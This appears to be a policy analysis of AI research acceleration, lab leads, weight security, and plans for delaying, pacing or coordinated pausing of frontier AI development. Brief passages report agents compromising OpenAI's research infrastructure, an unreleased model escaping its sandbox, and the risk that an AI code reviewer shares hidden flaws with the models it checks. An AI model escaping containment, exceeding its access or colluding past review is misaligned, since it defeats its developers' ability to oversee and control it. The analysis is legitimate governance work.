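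METR's 2x for Anthropic is still the best starting point, but the 2.5x to 3x it implies for software counts acceleration from every cause. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Let *m* be the overall speed-up, and *c* and *s* the ordinary growth from computing power and software. The software speed-up due to AI is then

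1 + 0.8 × (*m* − 1) × (1 + *c*/*s*)

With *m* at 2 and *c*/*s* between 0.5 and 1, this comes to 2.2x to 2.6x, a little short of the threshold. But METR's range for *m*, 1.3 to 3, widens the result to about 1.4x to 4.2x. Anthropic has probably not passed 3x by this measure, although it could have without outsiders being able to tell. Its public risk report in August said the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor overall.

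This route also makes research harder to oversee. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. Human review became a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes as well. If the models writing the code have a hidden flaw, the reviewer may share it. OpenAI had a more direct warning in July, when it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down the service it used for training.

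### Why a short lead can matter

Suppose that AI makes research five times as fast once a company's models reach a certain level, and that the leader reaches it on 1 January and the follower on 1 March. In those two months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in ten months at the old pace. The lead is still two months by the calendar, but the follower now faces a much more capable rival. Without the speed-up, the follower would need ten months to make the same progress. With METR's figure of 2x, the leader would make only four months' worth of progress in the same two months.

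If a thief copies the leader's weights on 1 March, they get all ten months of progress at once, along with the system that produced it. So as research accelerates, a short lead becomes more valuable and a single theft does more damage.

### How leads are lost

Clymer recommends that a developer prioritize securing its model weights over securing its ideas. One reason is that weights are easier to protect. An employee can explain a training method in conversation but can't recite the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. Large files also take longer to steal if hardware limits how much data can leave a building, which is one of the proposals Clymer finds promising. With a limit of 2 gigabytes a day, smuggling out a 2-terabyte model would take 1,000 days.

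The other reason for ranking weights first applies once AI can do strong research. A thief who steals the model can then use it to generate new ideas on demand, and Magma can do little to stop reckless scaling after that. If the thief steals only an idea, Magma can still decide whether its model produces more. Before AI reaches that level, the case for ranking weights first is weaker, because a stolen model soon goes out of date if the thief cannot improve it.

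Some of the protections take years to prepare. Clymer's list includes security features built into chips, checks on the hardware supply chain, and AI systems that monitor everything employees do, though this monitoring helps only if the systems are trustworthy. Clymer also wants government agencies involved early because they have long experience of breaking into companies. A developer cannot secure its lead alone, however, because thieves can target whichever frontier company has the weakest defences. If that company is two months behind Magma, anyone who steals from it will also be two months behind.

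Ideas are harder to keep from rivals, and keeping them secret has a downside for safety. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the company's redactions made METR's assessment harder to check. If the redacted material would have helped rivals, the secrecy protects Anthropic's lead and slows the race a little. But it also means the public has to trust the company about how fast it is moving.

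Distillation requires only access to a stronger model's outputs, so a rival can do it without theft or leaks. Keeping the best model private prevents this but gives up revenue. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation much harder and that Chinese companies are falling behind as a result, but this is one reader's impression. Even blocking distillation completely would not stop a well-funded rival from catching up by using its own chips and researchers.

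Amodei calls US export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment "a major contributor to the US's overall lead in AI" and wants to tighten them. The controls limit how large a model a Chinese developer can train and how many copies of a stolen model it can run, so they reduce the damage from a theft. They can't prevent theft or keep ideas and model outputs from crossing borders, which is why Amodei also calls for strong security standards for weights. They also don't affect competition among US companies, where the leads are shortest.

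### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Anthropic reports that within weeks the model had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and that patching flaws fast enough had become harder than finding them.

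In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend. It was unsure how much Mythos had improved at finding flaws in practice. OpenAI's unreleased models might also have been above the trend, so Mythos' lead over them could have been shorter than seven months.

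The restriction on models of this class lasted about two months, until Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Holding Mythos Preview back cost the company sales, but it also gave followers less to distil. It slowed Anthropic's research little or not at all, because the company's own researchers were already using the model in March.

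On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities under OpenAI's safety framework. This suggests that Anthropic's lead in hacking ability, the area where Mythos Preview stood out most, lasted roughly four months. It does not give an exact catch-up date, because OpenAI's framework and Epoch AI's trend measure different things.

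## When and how to spend the lead on safety

A lead makes a developer's models safer only if the developer spends the extra time on safety work instead of further capability gains. Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* gives rules for doing this, which apply after the 3x point.

### Clymer's rules after the 3x point

Magma should always choose a coordinated pause if a successful one is plausible. If not, it should aim to automate its research fully, unless rivals are likely to overtake it decisively. In that case it should "self-destruct", letting the others go ahead while it spends much more on safety.

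The case for staying in the race applies to a company that is "in the pack" of leaders. It can keep doing relevant safety research and acquiring chips for that work. It can also drop out later, even after automating its research, so it loses little by waiting.

A company that has fallen behind has less time to act. Suppose Magma is six months behind a reckless developer that is about to remove humans from its research. The leader's models may then improve much faster, and within a few months they may be in an unsafe state that is hard to recover from. By the time Magma's models are that strong, it will be too late to influence the leader. Clymer therefore argues that Magma should use its resources before then, perhaps by stopping all capabilities work to free chips and staff for safety. Stopping would also make Magma's warnings more credible, because officials might otherwise suspect it of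 trying to slow the leader to catch up.

Clymer calls the rules about automating and self-destructing "particularly weakly-held". They could change depending on how much Magma's exit would relieve the pressure on the leader or help Magma's advocacy. One commenter expected that if a company that was not in front self-destructed, its rivals would look on with "confusion/pity and keep going". If so, the rule on self-destructing has a flaw, because it recommends this only to companies that are behind. The freed chips and staff could still produce useful safety research, but it would help only if the companies still racing adopted it.

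### Slowing down alone

A leader that slows down alone can work out roughly how long its lead will last. Let *L* be the lead in months and *v* the leader's speed as a fraction of its rivals' speed. The gap shrinks by 1 − *v* months every month, so the lead lasts

*L* / (1 − *v*)

months. A two-month lead lasts two months if the leader stops completely and four if it continues at half speed. If speed is proportional to effort, both choices free the same amount of work for safety, equal to two months of everything the company normally spends on capabilities. In practice, the first people moved probably cost less speed than the last, which favours a long partial slowdown. A late, complete stop has a different advantage, which is that researchers can study more dangerous models.

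CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company is planning a late stop, though Anthropic has not published such a plan. On this reading, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It would then pause to "burn its lead" on alignment research, and finally let AI improve itself rapidly and gamble on a pivotal act, meaning an action drastic enough to end the danger from other people's AI.

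The critique makes several points in the strategy's favour. Lasting safety from extinction is very hard to achieve, and the strategy is one of the few fully laid-out plans for achieving it. Commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. CA23 also argues that people today are not especially moral, which might give Anthropic a reason to accumulate power itself.

But CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead left to spend on safety. Amodei's estimate that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart is less precise but consistent with this. At the tenfold speed in Clymer's example, one month would produce ten months of ordinary safety research, while the eight months in that example would produce more than six years' worth. A plan that depends on a final burst of safety work is much weaker if the burst is that short.

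Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk, committed the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, even if rivals did not pause. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It had hoped that rivals would make similar commitments, but they did not bind themselves as tightly.

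The new policy still has Anthropic delay development if it has a significant lead and sees a serious risk of catastrophe. This is close to Clymer's idea of spending a lead, and it avoids letting a less careful developer get ahead. However, Anthropic judges for itself whether its lead is significant. If CA23 is right about the size of the lead, it might not count as significant when the danger is greatest.

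### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

In November 2026 Anthropic slowed down in a more limited way, without waiting for its rivals. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to safety work.

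Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using that model for research to improve later models' capabilities (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei wants a law that would set the wait at 60 to 90 days at first and let a qualified agency lengthen it.

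The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the following medians:

| Measure | Postponement |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining, while other research continues | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout AI's rapid takeoff | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks. Nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks |
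| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months. Nearly all white-collar work: about 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians come from wide distributions. The last row is based on the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. Lifland also thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay.

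Even so, a six-week pretraining delay gains only a few days, while a two-week waiting period gains two weeks or more. During the pretraining delay, researchers can keep running experiments, improving algorithms and further training existing models, all with help from their best AI. They can apply what they have learned when pretraining starts in January, so the company recovers most of the lost time. A waiting period interrupts recursive self-improvement directly, because the newest model cannot yet help build its successor.

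The delays add up if a developer waits before using each new model. In a simplified example, a new model makes research 3 times as fast, while the previous one made it 2.5 times as fast. Using the older model for 14 days loses 7 days' worth of ordinary research, which the new model can make up in about 2.3 days. That is about as long as Lifland's estimate for the whole pretraining delay. If five more models each bring a similar proportional gain, the total loss reaches two weeks. Anthropic has so far adopted the wait only as an experiment, and most of the benefit depends on continuing it when research is fastest and each wait loses the most progress.

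Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the US companies are so close together. It may be substantial commercially, since a product could reach customers weeks late. But if Lifland's estimate is right, Anthropic gives up only a few days of progress towards the most powerful systems. Investors did not seem alarmed. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading so soon after the company's listing is weak evidence.

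The modelling measures only how long dangerous AI is postponed, but the delay has other purposes. If the six weeks allow Anthropic to secure its weights before it has a stronger model that others could steal, they could prevent a theft that would have wiped out the lead. Moving 100 people to safety work could also be worth more than a few days of delay, especially if they stay there after January.

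### Slowing down together

When rivals slow down too, safety work doesn't have to use up anyone's lead. Clymer wanted developers to prepare for this by agreeing in advance on what would trigger a slowdown. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes one such scheme. When a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its work and notifies the other developers, who also pause related work. They resume only after analysing the danger and meeting agreed safety thresholds. One version is entirely voluntary and relies on public pressure.

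OpenAI has shown that a competitor will sometimes pause training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer", according to *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026).

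Hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, to be adjusted as confidence in safety grows. They wanted common standards partly so that careful companies would not fall behind. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) noted in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* that they did not explain how to enforce the limit or mention a role for government.

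A shared limit needs a shared measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*th token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next, its loss over *N* tokens is

−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Perplexity is *e* raised to this number. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing evenly among four options. Better models have lower perplexity.

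Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they give competitors a clearer picture of its position. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed these data from 13 models and found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Anthropic responded with its own curve in December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes OpenAI's idea as a set of common limits that each lab would adopt individually. A lab would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

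Like the six-week delay, loss covers only pretraining. Kaplan points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore stay within its limit while its models became much more capable. Pachocki accepts that loss is also hard to compare between labs, and outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's test because it used private code. That makes it harder to dispel Zarkesh's suspicion that OpenAI may favour a measure that suits its position.

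Competition law is another obstacle because it restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Limits that each company adopts on its own may be legally safer, but they are easier to abandon.

Companies must also be able to check on each other. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Anthropic's warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever continues during a pause could inherit the lead. To address this, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access who would check whether a company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and examine its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators.

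### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who often analyzes technology executives' manifestos, believes that Amodei means what he says but objects to letting AI companies design their own oversight. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them and threatens heavy fines. Without such a requirement, he argues, evaluators who earn a fraction of what the company's staff earn will eventually apply for jobs there. If the company's funders match staff salaries, the evaluators will hardly be independent. Karpf also thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way.

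METR's work at Anthropic gives this objection some support. Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence in one assessment and dropped a planned check of how it divides its chips. But METR's reviewers published harsh conclusions about the company's risk report without redactions, so voluntary access has had some value. Such access is least dependable when a finding would force the company to stop, because the company can withdraw it.

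Karpf wrote in September. By November, Amodei was proposing a law that would require embedded evaluators and outside testing, and would let the government block releases and even internal training that posed an unacceptable risk. This answers part of the objection, though a law modelled on Anthropic's existing practices would still burden Anthropic less than its rivals. Lifland supports these powers despite expecting difficult judgement calls, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own activities.

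Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how the government should slow AI development. Amodei wants it to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. The AI Futures Project would prefer it to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap would slow the research itself, including the kind of work that continued during Anthropic's pretraining delay, and would not require regulators to decide whether each model was safe enough.

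### Pacing or pausing

In June 2026, according to Futurism, Anthropic wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development. By November, Amodei was rejecting a pause as both infeasible and undesirable. Wanting the option of a pause is consistent with thinking one is infeasible now, but calling a pause undesirable is a stronger objection. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

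Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

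The two sides disagree mainly about how much time safety needs. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI speeding up the safety research, and that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long". Amodei puts that lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so even an extra year or two would probably use it up, unless China also slowed down or fell further behind.

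Amodei hopes to hold China back partly through tighter export controls, and Mowshowitz agrees with him that the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. That advantage may allow a slowdown of a few months, but one of several years would need an agreement with China. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai also concludes that a pause of the kind Anthropic described would require both countries to take part.

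The order of the steps may matter less than this dispute suggests. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* accepts that it may be good to start with domestic regulation, although the group's own more ambitious plan puts international coordination first. The United States could test waiting periods and inspections at home before negotiators tried to apply them abroad. But Chinese developers would be catching up while the United States slowed down alone, so talks would have to start before the domestic system was finished.
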